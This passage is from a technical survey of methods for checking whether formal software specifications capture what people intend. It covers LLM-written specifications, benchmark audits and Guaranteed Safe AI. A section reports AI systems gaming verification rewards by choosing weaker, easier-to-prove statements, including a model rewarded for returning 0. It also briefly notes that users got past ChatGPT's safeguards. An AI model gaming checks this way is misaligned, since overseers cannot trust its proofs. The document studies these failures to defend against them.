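A computer cannot evaluate "for every x" by trying all numbers, so the tool uses the Dafny verifier. The tool keeps the specification and replaces the program with one that returns a fixed answer for a fixed input. If the verifier proves this program meets the specification, the specification accepts that input and answer. A failed proof is harder to interpret, since verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements. Lahiri scores only specifications that the verifier has accepted for all the correct outputs. The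 proof for an altered output should need nearly the same reasoning, so if it fails, the specification probably rejects that output.

The tool could handle 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. The scores mostly matched the reviewers' labels, with "strong" specifications above 0.66 and "weak" ones below. At least three "strong" specifications were too weak. One of them, for removing the elements of one list from another, had the same one-way arrow as the shared-elements specification.

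In three other tasks, the specification rejected a test because the test was wrong. Someone copying the tests from Python had entered the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The check was still useful because it exposed a mistake in K, but a person had to work out whether the specification or the test was wrong.

The score also depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. For lists, it drops an element or inserts a random number. Lahiri's postcondition for removing every repeated number accepts 1, 1, 3, 4 when the correct answer is 1, 3, 4. It rejects the correct answer with an element dropped or a number such as 7 inserted, so the tool would detect the flaw only if it happened to insert another 1, 3 or 4. Lahiri therefore wants altered outputs that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make.

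An altered answer can still be correct. In the shared-elements example, nobody asked for a particular order, so a specification should not be marked down for accepting the list with 4 and 5 swapped.

Property-based testing automatically generates many inputs and checks whether a general rule holds for each. According to a post announcing *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, this technique flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as requiring too little.

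When a specification fails a test, somebody still has to find the faulty line. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, split the English description into separate requirements and record which one each test belongs to. A failed test can then be traced to its requirement, and a language model can repair only that part of the specification.

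### Altered programs

If a program has been proved to meet its specification, people can test the specification by changing the program and checking whether the proof still works. Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, gives the example of a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Its specification requires each number in the result to be 1 more than the number at the same position in the input. An altered version that also deletes the last number still meets this specification, so the specification needs to require the two lists to have the same length.

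However, people often leave things out of a specification deliberately. A sorting specification should allow any method of sorting, so replacing one good method with another reveals no mistake. Ji's tool, Fast, uses the program's tests to help decide:

| | Altered program passes the tests | Altered program fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It meets the specification | The omission may be deliberate, or the tests may have missed it too | The specification probably omits something people want |
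| It violates the specification | The tests may omit something | Nothing to report |

For the list function, a test that expects 0, 1, 2 to become 1, 2, 3 fails on the altered version, which returns 1, 2. The reasoning depends on different people writing the program, the specification and the tests, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. If one language model writes all three, the tests are a much less reliable guide.

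Altered programs that pass the tests but violate the specification are also worth checking. Ji takes them as a sign that the tests are incomplete, but the specification could also be too strict, for example if it requires a stable sort that an airline doesn't need.

Ji applied Fast to the core of Diem, a payment network with an extensive formal specification. Fast found 404 places where it could change the code, and 16 altered programs still met the specification. Thirteen of them revealed real omissions in the specification, which have since been repaired. The tests caught eight of these 13, and Ji confirmed the other five by hand.

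The most serious omission concerned the sequence number, a counter that should go up by 1 with each transaction. Fast changed the 1 to 0, and the proof still passed. If the counter never increased, an attacker could resubmit an old transaction and have it carried out again. Adding one condition to the specification fixed the omission.

The three harmless cases show how false alarms arise. One changed "at least" to "more than" in code that subtracts a withdrawal from a balance but never goes below zero:

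```
if amount ≥ balance then 0 else balance − amount
```

When the two numbers are equal, both branches give 0, so the altered program behaves exactly like the original. The other two alterations each changed one of two zeros that the program multiplies to get a fee, so the fee stayed at zero.

Ji's second case was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It had 6,772 places to change and its proofs take tens of minutes, so Fast could not try every combination. It kept the altered programs that came closest to passing and altered those again. After 72 hours, it had 348 that met the specification. Ji examined 22 and found that 21 revealed omissions. That proportion may not hold for the other 326, because Ji gave priority to programs that failed the tests. In one program, Fast reversed a check that makes sure some data exists before the program uses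 it. The program would crash if it reached that line, but it passed both the proof and the tests.

Fast can also miss omissions because of loop invariants. If a change to a loop makes its invariant false, the verifier rejects the program, even though the postcondition might have allowed the new behaviour. The tool then treats the specification as stricter than it is.

### Altered specifications

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec* (2024), change the specification and leave the program alone. Suppose a program computes the absolute value of x, so that both 5 and −5 give 5, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A tool might try this change:

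```
original:   result ≥ 0
altered:    result ≥ x
```

The program meets both versions, but for x = 5, a result of 2 satisfies only the original. A person can see that 2 is not the absolute value of 5 and conclude that the original specification is too weak.

The tool discards altered versions that are weaker than the original, such as "result ≥ −1", because every program that meets the original also meets those. It also discards vacuous ones. The tool can compare specifications in this way because they are logical statements; comparing programs is much harder. Specifications are also usually shorter than programs, so there are fewer changes to try. But as Ji points out, tests cannot help to judge the result, because the program hasn't changed.

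IronSpec found ten mistakes in the specifications of six real verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. Two were found by altering the specifications and checking whether the program still satisfied them. For example, the specification of a verified file server, daisy-nfsd, would have allowed a version in which some operations always return an error. Across all the specifications in the study, the program still satisfied 61 altered versions, 13 of which the researchers judged to be false alarms. The check took up to about three hours on the largest systems, using 21 servers.

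A much simpler check, which needs no proof, found five of the ten mistakes. It warns if the postconditions never mention the input or leave some part of the output unrestricted. The sorting specification that requires only an ordered result would trigger the first warning. In Amazon's encryption library, this check led the researchers to a specification under which "encrypt" could return a single zero byte for every message.

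### Parts that make no difference

Beer and colleagues' definition of vacuity leads to a practical check, which is to replace part of a property and see whether it still holds. Here is the hospital's privacy rule with an unnecessary condition added, and two replacements:

```
property:        reads(u, r, t) ∧ admitted(patient(r), t)  →  inCareTeam(u, patient(r), t)

replacement 1:   reads(u, r, t) ∧ true                     →  inCareTeam(u, patient(r), t)

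replacement 2:   reads(u, r, t) ∧ admitted(patient(r), t)  →  false
```

If replacement 1 holds, the rule about care teams is true whether or not the patient is in hospital, so the hospital can delete that condition and get a shorter, stronger theorem. If replacement 2 holds, nobody in the model ever reads the record of a patient in hospital, perhaps because somebody forgot to include reading in the model. The property then holds regardless of who is on the care team.

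The same check works on assumptions. A search for a contradiction missed the problem with the mechanical lock on reverse thrust, but replacing the conclusion of "never in the air" with "false" reveals it:

```
W, S  ⊢  reverse_available → false
```

This means that reverse thrust is never available, which no airline wants.

An even simpler check is to have the verifier try to prove "false" from a program's precondition. If the proof succeeds, no input satisfies the precondition. A failed proof is weaker evidence that some input does, because a contradiction might exist but be too hard for the verifier to find.

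Vacuity checks take little effort because their only stand-in for the user is the assumption that people put each part of a property there for a reason. This also limits what they can find. They would not flag the shared-elements specification or "the output is in order", for instance, because neither is vacuous. But the mistakes they do find can be expensive. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified program at the cryptocurrency company Notional Finance that was already in use when the company found, in 2022, that the program might let someone spend the same money twice. Part of its specification was vacuous, and people had missed this when they read it.

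### Facts that should and should not follow

People can also write down what they expect a specification to imply and try to prove it. Goldweber and colleagues call the results spec-testing proofs. For the sorting specification that requires only order, one might be:

```
input  = 42, 1, 500
output = 42, 500

expected:   the specification rejects this pair
```

The verifier cannot prove this. The specification may be wrong, or the proof may need more help from a person. Goldweber and colleagues recommend trying to prove the opposite before doing any more work. Here the verifier can prove that the specification accepts the pair, which confirms the mistake. In their own small examples, only 30% of 70 such proofs needed help from a person, and that help averaged fewer than two lines.

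A good set of proofs tests the specification on both wrong answers that it should reject and right answers that it should accept. In the researchers' experiments on sorting, either kind of proof alone missed some of the mistakes they had planted.

The method also works on assumptions about the world. QBFT is a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its proof relied on a model of what a malicious computer can do. The researchers tried to prove that, in this model, such a computer could copy a signature out of one message and send it in another, and found that the model did not always allow this.

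Correcting the model's mistaken restriction on copying invalidated the proof that the whole protocol was safe. The model also let malicious computers use honest computers' signatures without ever having received them, and a related mistake affected the creation of new blocks. The restriction on copying had hidden the damage these two mistakes could do, so the main proof had passed with all three in its assumptions.

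Here K is whatever the tester believes should follow. The researchers found the mistakes without being experts in these systems, but writing a full set of proofs for the largest system took several days. A tester also has to think of the right example, so someone who never considers copied signatures will not write a proof about them.

### Asking the user

It makes sense to ask people about the cases where their answer will be most informative. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, is the tool behind the earlier question about whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 share 2, 2. It works like this:

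1. The user describes a program in English.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
3. The tool looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results.
4. It shows the user a test for such an input, and the user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef".
5. The tool uses the answer to discard or rank the candidates, and repeats the process.

If every question split the remaining candidates in half, three answers would reduce eight candidates to one. A question with the same answer under every candidate would eliminate none of them, even if the user had to think hard about it.

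In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged whether AI-generated code did what it should rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. The developers also found the work less mentally demanding, and most preferred using the tool. However, the study was small and used short benchmark problems. In real work, people may be less sure what they want.

TiCoder outputs a program and a list of approved tests, so it does not produce a specification for all inputs. These tests can serve as K in Lahiri's scoring method. The same idea could also help someone choose between two specifications. For "remove the duplicates", a tool could find that the two readings differ on the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and show the user both results.

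The method depends on the candidates disagreeing. If they all make the same wrong assumption, as the six language models did when Councilman and colleagues asked them to copy a file, there is no disagreement for the tool to ask about.

### Translating back to English

Someone who has just read "the counter is never negative" may see that meaning in a formula that doesn't express it. In *New open tool*, fernanda announces claimcheck, which tries to avoid this by translating formal statements back into English without showing the translator the original requirement. According to Socket's *claimcheck* page, one language model translates the Dafny statements and a second compares the translations with the requirements. Each statement is then "confirmed" or "disputed".

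For example, a programmer might claim that this statement covers the requirement about the counter:

```
precondition:   m ≥ 0
postcondition:  m ≥ 0
```

A translator who doesn't know the requirement should write something like "if m is not negative, then m is not negative". The second model can then detect that this is true of any number and doesn't constrain the counter.

The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and statements, having deliberately made eight of the statements wrong:

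| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separate models, with the requirement hidden from the translator | 104 of 108 (three runs) |
| One model, told to translate before it reads the requirement | 31 of 36 |
| Claude Code, which sees everything at once | 25 of 36 |

The last method did worse than a checker that confirmed every statement, which would get 28 of 36 right. The first did much better, with four errors in 108 verdicts, but only 24 of those verdicts were on wrong statements. If all four errors were among those 24, it missed a sixth of them. Hiding the requirement probably helped, although the methods also used different models and checked different numbers of statements at a time. These results come from the developers' own tests on five small applications.

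Translation can also hide a misleading definition. If a statement uses the predicate "prime", a translator who doesn't see the definition will probably write "prime", and the comparison will succeed even if the definition counts 1 as prime. The translator therefore needs the definitions too, but if there are several thousand of them, the translation would be long enough to need checking itself.

The basic method also covers only requirements that somebody has paired with a statement. Socket shows that a later version reports a "gap" when a programmer has written a requirement next to a function but given it no formal conditions, though this version still cannot report a requirement that nobody wrote.

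### What each method can catch

The methods are good at finding different kinds of mistake:

| Method | Stand-in for the user | Too weak: A contains pairs outside J | Too strict: J contains pairs outside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and altered outputs | Known correct answers | If the tool tries one of those pairs | If a test contains one of those pairs |
| Altered programs | The program and its tests | If a small change to the program produces one | Occasionally, as a hint |
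| Altered specifications | The program | If the program behaves better than A requires | No |
| Vacuity checks | The idea that every part has a purpose | If a part has no effect | No |
| Expected consequences | The tester's expectations | If the tester thinks of a suitable case | If the tester thinks of a suitable case |
| Questions to the user | The user's answers to a few questions | If the candidate programs disagree there | If the candidate programs disagree there |
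| Translation back to English | The written requirement | If the translation shows the difference | If the translation shows the difference |

Combining these methods helps most when their stand-ins for what people meant are independent. If a programmer misunderstands what a hospital means by "care team" and then writes the requirement, the tests and the program, most of these methods will compare one version of the misunderstanding with another. Asking a ward manager could reveal the mistake, but only if the question is about someone the programmer has wrongly included in the team or left out of it.

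None of the methods can show that an assumption about the world is true, for example, that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it moves on a runway. They also cannot settle cases that people have not decided, such as the one about parents and teenagers.

Tests of a specification can also check only what its formal vocabulary can describe. Checking pairs of inputs and outputs can't reveal that a sorting program is too slow, and a tester could have proved hundreds of expected facts about the model of the WPA2 key exchange without finding the KRACK attack.

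## How faithful specifications written by language models are

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the English it translates. *Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of English into formal statements. In 2026 several research groups measured how often language models write faithful specifications. Their headline figures range from about 20% to almost 99%. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also disagreed about what counts as correct.

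### Acceptance by a verifier

Wang and colleagues measured how often Verus accepts a program and proof whose specification is wrong. They collected 13,716 files for 762 small programming tasks, each containing a Rust function with a specification and proof by one of five language models. Verus accepted 7,134 of the files, and the researchers ran three checks on 7,081 of those:

1. Is the precondition impossible to satisfy, or the postcondition always true?
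2. Does the specification give the right verdict on a set of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs?
3. Can Verus prove it equivalent to the reference specification that came with the task?

Only 2,995 of the accepted specifications (42.3%) passed all three checks. The checks flagged 3,790, and at least one check could not finish for the other 296.

The real share of faithful specifications is probably higher than 42.3%. For 55% of the flagged ones, about a third of all accepted specifications, the only evidence of a fault is that Verus failed to prove part of the equivalence, which is not conclusive. The rest, about 24% of all accepted specifications, usually had a counterexample or a proof that they were vacuous, which demonstrates a fault, at least when judged by the reference.

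Acceptance rates are also a poor way to compare models. With the same software managing the prompts, the acceptance rate for DeepSeek-Reasoner's files was 24 percentage points higher than for Llama 4 Maverick's, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's specifications were not clearly more likely to be equivalent to the references.

A file that the verifier rejects can still contain a good specification. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three models 303 C functions and asked them to add everything VeriFast needs for a proof. VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which memory each function may use, and it accepted only 31.4% of the 2,727 results. But when the researchers compared the preconditions and postconditions with the ones they had asked for, they judged 87% equivalent and another 5% stronger. Most of the errors they analysed came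 from the models' poor knowledge of this kind of verifier.

The combined figure of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because two-thirds of the time the model received the conditions in VeriFast's own language and only had to leave them alone:

| What the model received | Equivalent or stronger | Weaker | Changed in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 752 of 909 (83%) | 114 | 43 |
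| Formal conditions | 884 of 909 (97%) | 2 | 23 |
| Formal conditions with extra details for the proof | 885 of 909 (97%) | 0 | 24 |

The models weakened the conditions in one case out of eight when they started from English descriptions. The researchers often disagreed about these cases because the descriptions were ambiguous.

Some of the descriptions also required very little. One function adds an item to the end of a list, but its description requires only that the input and output lists never loop back on themselves. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy this. A model could therefore translate the description perfectly and still produce a specification too weak to ensure that the item is added.

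### Specifications for contest problems

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested translation from English on harder problems. They asked AI agents to write a Verus specification, but no program or proof, for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. An agent had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and could try its draft on three sample tests. The researchers then ran the specification on a much larger set of hidden tests and counted it as correct only if it passed them all. Many of these tests came from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break one another's programs.

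The researchers illustrate the possible mistakes with a simpler problem. A program receives a sorted list and a number k, and has to return the position where k first occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. Here are four ways to get the specification wrong:

| Mistake | Test that reveals it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list | Too weak: the program may return anything for this list |
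| The precondition does not require the list to be sorted | 3, 2, 3 is not a valid list | Too strict: the program has to handle unsorted lists too |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Searching the valid list for 24 should give −1 | Too strict: it rejects the right answer |
| The postcondition accepts any position where k occurs | Searching the valid list for 20 should not give 3 | Too weak: it accepts a wrong answer |

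The results for the real problems were as follows:

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test with a valid input or correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The right-hand column leaves out the test cases that a specification should reject. For GPT-5.3-Codex the two columns differ by almost 19 points, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every case they should have but also at least one they should have rejected. All three sample tests were cases to accept, so a specification that accepted everything would have passed them. However, the agents were told that a specification must also reject wrong answers.

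The bottom three models often wrote specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect their ability to write valid Verus. Most of the problems were feasible, since at least one model passed every test on at least 86% of them.

Models could often write a correct program for a problem they had specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly and that had only one right answer for each input. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. This may be because a program only has to produce the right answer, while a specification has to rule out every wrong one. For example, a program can find the largest rectangle in a picture by following a known method, but the specification has to state that no larger rectangle exists.

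Asking a model to check specifications catches many mistakes but not all. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge specifications it had written, including 191 that compiled but failed at least one test. It accepted 49 of these (26%). A different model might have done better, because a model that misreads a problem when writing a specification may misread it again when judging the result.

Tests can also miss errors in a specification. Of the specifications that passed every test in the study by Wang and colleagues, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the references. But that study had about 15 test cases per task, while Agarwal and colleagues had about 230 per problem in Verus-SpecGym, so passing every test there is stronger evidence that a specification is faithful.

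### When the reference is wrong

A proof of equivalence covers every input, but it shows that a specification is faithful only if the reference specification is faithful too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. For each problem, a model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to one written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification.

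The researchers gave the problems to three AI agents. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, did best at writing specifications. Across three prompts, it produced at least one "arguably valid" specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%), but it proved that one of its specifications was equivalent to the reference for only 67 (41.6%).

Most of the difference came from mistakes in CLEVER. The audit found that 80 of the references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's own authors reviewed and accepted every one of these findings. In 15 of them, somebody had written "and" where the problem needed "if … then". With a made-up condition, the mistake looks like this:

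```
intended:   n ≥ 0  →  result = n + 1
written:    n ≥ 0  ∧  result = n + 1
```

The intended version specifies the result when n is not negative. The written version also requires n not to be negative, which no program can ensure because n is its input.

A reference like this can distort the equivalence test. CLEVER's theorem states that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true even if they describe different tasks. Claude proved two such theorems, both for problems with a known flaw.

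For another 13 problems, the reference was reasonable, but so was a different reading of the English. The researchers asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. It wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched a reference.

The 98.8% figure needs some caution because Claude judged its own specifications. When it could not prove that a specification matched the reference, it had to explain why. The researchers counted the specification as valid if Claude found fault only with the reference or concluded that both readings were defensible. They inspected Claude's arguments and found them reliable, but the CLEVER team reviewed only its verdicts on the benchmark. A problem also counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

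In a single run with the simplest prompt, Claude wrote valid specifications for 147 problems (91.3%) and found fault with its own specification in ten cases. If it had missed the same share of its mistakes as GPT-5.3-Codex did, three or four more specifications would be wrong and about 89% would be valid. Machine-checked proofs give a firmer lower bound. For 65 of the 80 problems with a sound reference specification (81%), Claude proved at least one of its specifications equivalent to the reference.

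Bad references also occur outside CLEVER. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 of their 762 references, chosen mostly because the models' specifications differed from them in suspicious ways, and found probable defects in 36. One of the 36, for a program that finds the smallest number in a list, did not require the result to be in the list, but all 11 accepted specifications, from five models, included that condition. After the researchers added it to the reference, Verus could prove ten of the 11 equivalent to the reference.

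### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the model worked on | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contest problems in English | Passing every hidden test | 22–78% |
| Wang and colleagues | Small programming tasks in Rust | Passing three checks, among files that Verus accepted | 42% |
| Fan and colleagues | C functions with English or formal conditions | People judged the conditions equivalent or stronger | 92% |
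| Sosso and colleagues | Short exercises in English | The agent judged at least one specification valid | 99% |
| Sosso and colleagues | Short exercises in English | The agent proved at least one equivalent to the reference | 42% |

The last two rows describe the same agent on the same problems, so changing what counts as success changed the result by 57 points.

Task size also affects how faithful the specifications are. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51% on the contest problems in Verus-SpecGym and at least 91% on the short exercises in the CLEVER audit. The scoring differed, but contest problems also tend to be longer and have more conditions on the input. In Verus-SpecGym, models did worse on problems that Codeforces rates as harder.

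Models also do better when the prompt is more detailed or more precise. When Sosso and colleagues added general advice, examples of the function in use and some tests in a second prompt, the number of valid specifications from Claude rose from 147 to 157, and the number in which it found its own mistakes fell from ten to two. Fan and colleagues saw a similar improvement, from 83% to 97%, when they replaced the English descriptions with formal conditions.

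The studies by Wang et al. and Fan et al. used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones would probably do better. On the other hand, all four studies used small, self-contained problems. The people who set a contest problem have already decided the right answer for every valid input, while the clients of a large software project usually haven't.

### Translating false statements

One use of autoformalisation in mathematics is checking reasoning. A system translates each step of an argument into Lean, and a prover tries to prove the translation. This works only if false steps remain false in translation. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. A *silent correction* turns a false statement into a true formal one, and an *error induction* turns a true statement into a false formal one.

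The study started with 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, ranging from school word problems to olympiad mathematics. A language model then changed each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove each translation or its negation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, that translation cannot be faithful.

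Their main example is a step that begins with 3^x = 5. The original contains the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51. Suppose the step is about 3^(x+2), which is 9 times 3^x and therefore equals 45. A system called Kimina translated the original with x as a real number, but translated the altered version with x as a natural number:

```
original:              x : ℝ,  3^x = 5   ⊢   3^(x+2) = 45     true
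altered, faithful:     x : ℝ,  3^x = 5   ⊢   3^(x+2) = 51     false
altered, by Kimina:    x : ℕ,  3^x = 5   ⊢   3^(x+2) = 51     true
```

The real number x ≈ 1.465 satisfies 3^x = 5, and for that x the conclusion with 51 is false. But no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. One letter in Kimina's translation restricts x to the natural numbers, so its version holds vacuously and would hold with any number in place of 51. Someone using it to check the argument would see a valid proof and conclude that the false step was right.

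Four of the eight systems, including Kimina, were fairly small models fine-tuned, or trained further, to write Lean, and all four made many silent corrections. One of them, Goedel, was the best at translating true steps and made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer.

Cornish and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned systems that are better at formalising correct reasoning also silently correct more errors. This may be partly because the weaker systems often produced no usable Lean, so they had no chance to correct anything. The pattern is also based on only four fine-tuned systems. The general-purpose models are better evidence that the training matters, since they usually produced usable Lean and still corrected fewer errors. The researchers think silent correction is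 a likely side effect of training systems to write Lean that can be proved.

The test can show that a translation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The test also misses any silently corrected statement that the prover fails to prove, so the real rate of silent correction may be higher than the measured rate.

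A translator that silently corrects errors would be especially unhelpful for students. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets undergraduates write proofs in ordinary English and has Lean check each step. Suppose a student assumes a > b and b > c and concludes that c > a. A translator that looks for a provable statement might change the conclusion to a > c, and the tool would then mark the student's mistake as correct. The designers therefore want the translation to follow the student's argument, including its errors.

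LeanSide also shows the student an English translation of each Lean statement next to the original step. A student who wrote "c > a" and sees "a > c" beside it can tell that the system mistranslated the step. As with claimcheck, though, an error in translating the Lean back to English could hide an error in the Lean itself.

### The incentive to weaken a statement

If a system writes both a statement and its proof, it can succeed by choosing a statement that is easy to prove. Suppose it can prove that 60% of programs meet the full sorting specification, and that 90% meet a weaker one that requires only an ordered output. If its developers reward it for accepted proofs, training will favour the weaker specification, even if nobody wanted that.

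Tan's experiment, in which a model earned its reward with a program that returned 0, is the most direct evidence of this problem. The results from FaithformBench fit it too. Wang and colleagues found that weak specifications can also mislead people who compare systems. They ran GPT-4o with two sets of software for generating specifications and proofs, AutoVerus and StarVerus:

| | AutoVerus | StarVerus |
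|---|---|---|
| Files that Verus accepted | 77.0% | 73.4% |
| Specifications with a postcondition that is always true | 12.6% | 0.4% |

AutoVerus scores higher if only accepted files are counted, so a higher score can coincide with vacuous specifications. This doesn't show that either program was selecting for them.

The VeriFast study is evidence that models don't always weaken a specification to make it easier to verify. Models given formal conditions were free to change them, and about 65% of their attempts failed verification, but they weakened the conditions in only two of 1,818 cases. However, these models weren't rewarded for finishing a proof. A system that trains on thousands of problems, or keeps trying until something passes, has more opportunity to discover that weaker statements pass verification.

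### Fixing the statement before the proof

The obvious remedy is to agree on the statement first and forbid the system to change it. A tool can then reject the finished file if the statement, or any definition the statement uses, differs from the approved version. The grader in lf-lean made a similar check.

Fan and colleagues warn that this rule would make some programs impossible to verify, because their specifications need strengthening first. For example, to prove that the function for adding to a list doesn't leak memory, the specification has to state that each item occupies its own allocated block. If the approved version left that out, the proof would fail even though the program was correct. A more flexible rule could let the system change the specification as long as it proved that every program meeting the new version also meets the approved one.

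Giving the system an alternative to changing the statement also helps. Sosso and colleagues let their agents report that a task was impossible and explain why. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against CLEVER's references, it reported that the reference was at fault in 42 cases, and the audit confirmed a flaw in all 42 problems.

Developers can also change what they reward. Cornish and colleagues suggest including false statements in the training data so that systems learn to preserve errors. Wang and colleagues recommend showing a model the test cases that its specification gets wrong, then verifying the revised version. Some tests should stay hidden, as in Verus-SpecGym, or the model may learn to satisfy only the ones it sees. The model in the 123-library study had less room to choose an easy statement because the specifications came from existing tests.

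Trying to prove an approved statement does not reliably reveal mistakes in it. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of CLEVER's flawed reference specifications. It did so more often when the flaw made the specification weaker, so somebody has to look for missing conditions before the proof begins.

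## Specifying safety for AI systems that act in the world

To specify the safety of an AI system that drives a car or advises patients, people have to describe its effects outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to do this, called Guaranteed Safe AI. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

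Some researchers want proofs of safety because testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation.

### A guarantee relative to a model

A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with three things besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
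- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

The world model plays the same role as Jackson's assumptions W. The safety specification is closer to his requirement R than to his specification S, because it is about outcomes in the world.

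Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of producing each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales are long, and these examples come from near their ends:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | A complete description of everything people might want, in every context |
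| Verifier | Whatever tests somebody thinks of | A proof short enough for people to read |

A verifier's proof that a robot never injures anyone applies only to the robot in the world model. The real robot could still injure someone if the model is wrong about how people move, or if the specification doesn't count burns as injuries.

The guarantee can allow for some uncertainty about the model. Suppose there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step that the model is wrong, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for 1,000 steps. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least:

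```
(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰  ≈  0.37
```

A 99.9% guarantee over the same period would require the chance of an error at each step to be about one in a million. Somebody has to estimate that chance from evidence about the world, because the proof doesn't establish it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing what each person might do and proving the system safe for everything on the list, so that the proof doesn't depend on predicting which of those things people will do. But somebody will eventually do something that isn't on the list if it leaves out too much, and no useful system will be safe for everything on it if it includes too much.

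### Defining harm

The authors would like to be able to specify that an AI system never harms anyone. In an appendix, they sketch a definition that uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that determine how changing one would change the others. The model also gives each outcome a *utility*, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is, and sets a *default* utility that counts as normal in the situation. Harm then looks like this:

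```
choosing x causes harm  :=

  there is an alternative x′, and there are outcomes o and o′, such that
      choosing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′
    ∧ utility(o) < default
    ∧ utility(o) < utility(o′)
```

Suppose an AI system prescribes drug A to a patient, who partly recovers. The utility of this outcome is 0.6, whereas drug B would have led to 0.9 and no treatment to 0.3. If the default is what happens without treatment, prescribing A did no harm, because 0.6 is above 0.3. If the default is the best available treatment, prescribing A did harm, because 0.6 is below 0.9 and the system could have prescribed B. Doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about which default to use, and whoever writes the model makes that choice under the definition.

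The utilities are just as open to dispute, since somebody has to decide how a longer life in pain compares with a shorter one without it. The causal model also has to include what B would have done for this particular patient, which nobody can observe.

Causation needs a careful definition. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different if the system had acted differently. But if two AI systems both order a hospital's power to be cut, and either order alone would have been enough, then by this test neither caused the power cut. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated than the one they give. They call their definition of harm a starting point and say that putting it into a realistic world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

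They also discuss other ways to specify safety, each of which needs something that is hard to provide:

| Suggestion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Forbid advice that leads to harm | A very detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice |
| Forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful | A reliable way to find out what the system believes |
| Learn people's preferences from data | Data that fits only one set of preferences, which most data doesn't, however much there is |
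| Let a neural network decide whether a concept such as "injured" applies | Trust in a component that people can't read |
| Forbid more than necessary, such as any incentive to influence the outside world | A definition of "influence" that still allows the system to be useful |
| Specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts | An outcome that is easier to define than the parts' tasks |

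The last suggestion works well for cars. A collision is fairly easy to define, but nobody can write a formula that determines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of formal rules for self-driving cars from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that testing alone can't establish safety. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car has at most a one in a billion chance per hour of causing a death, and that any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

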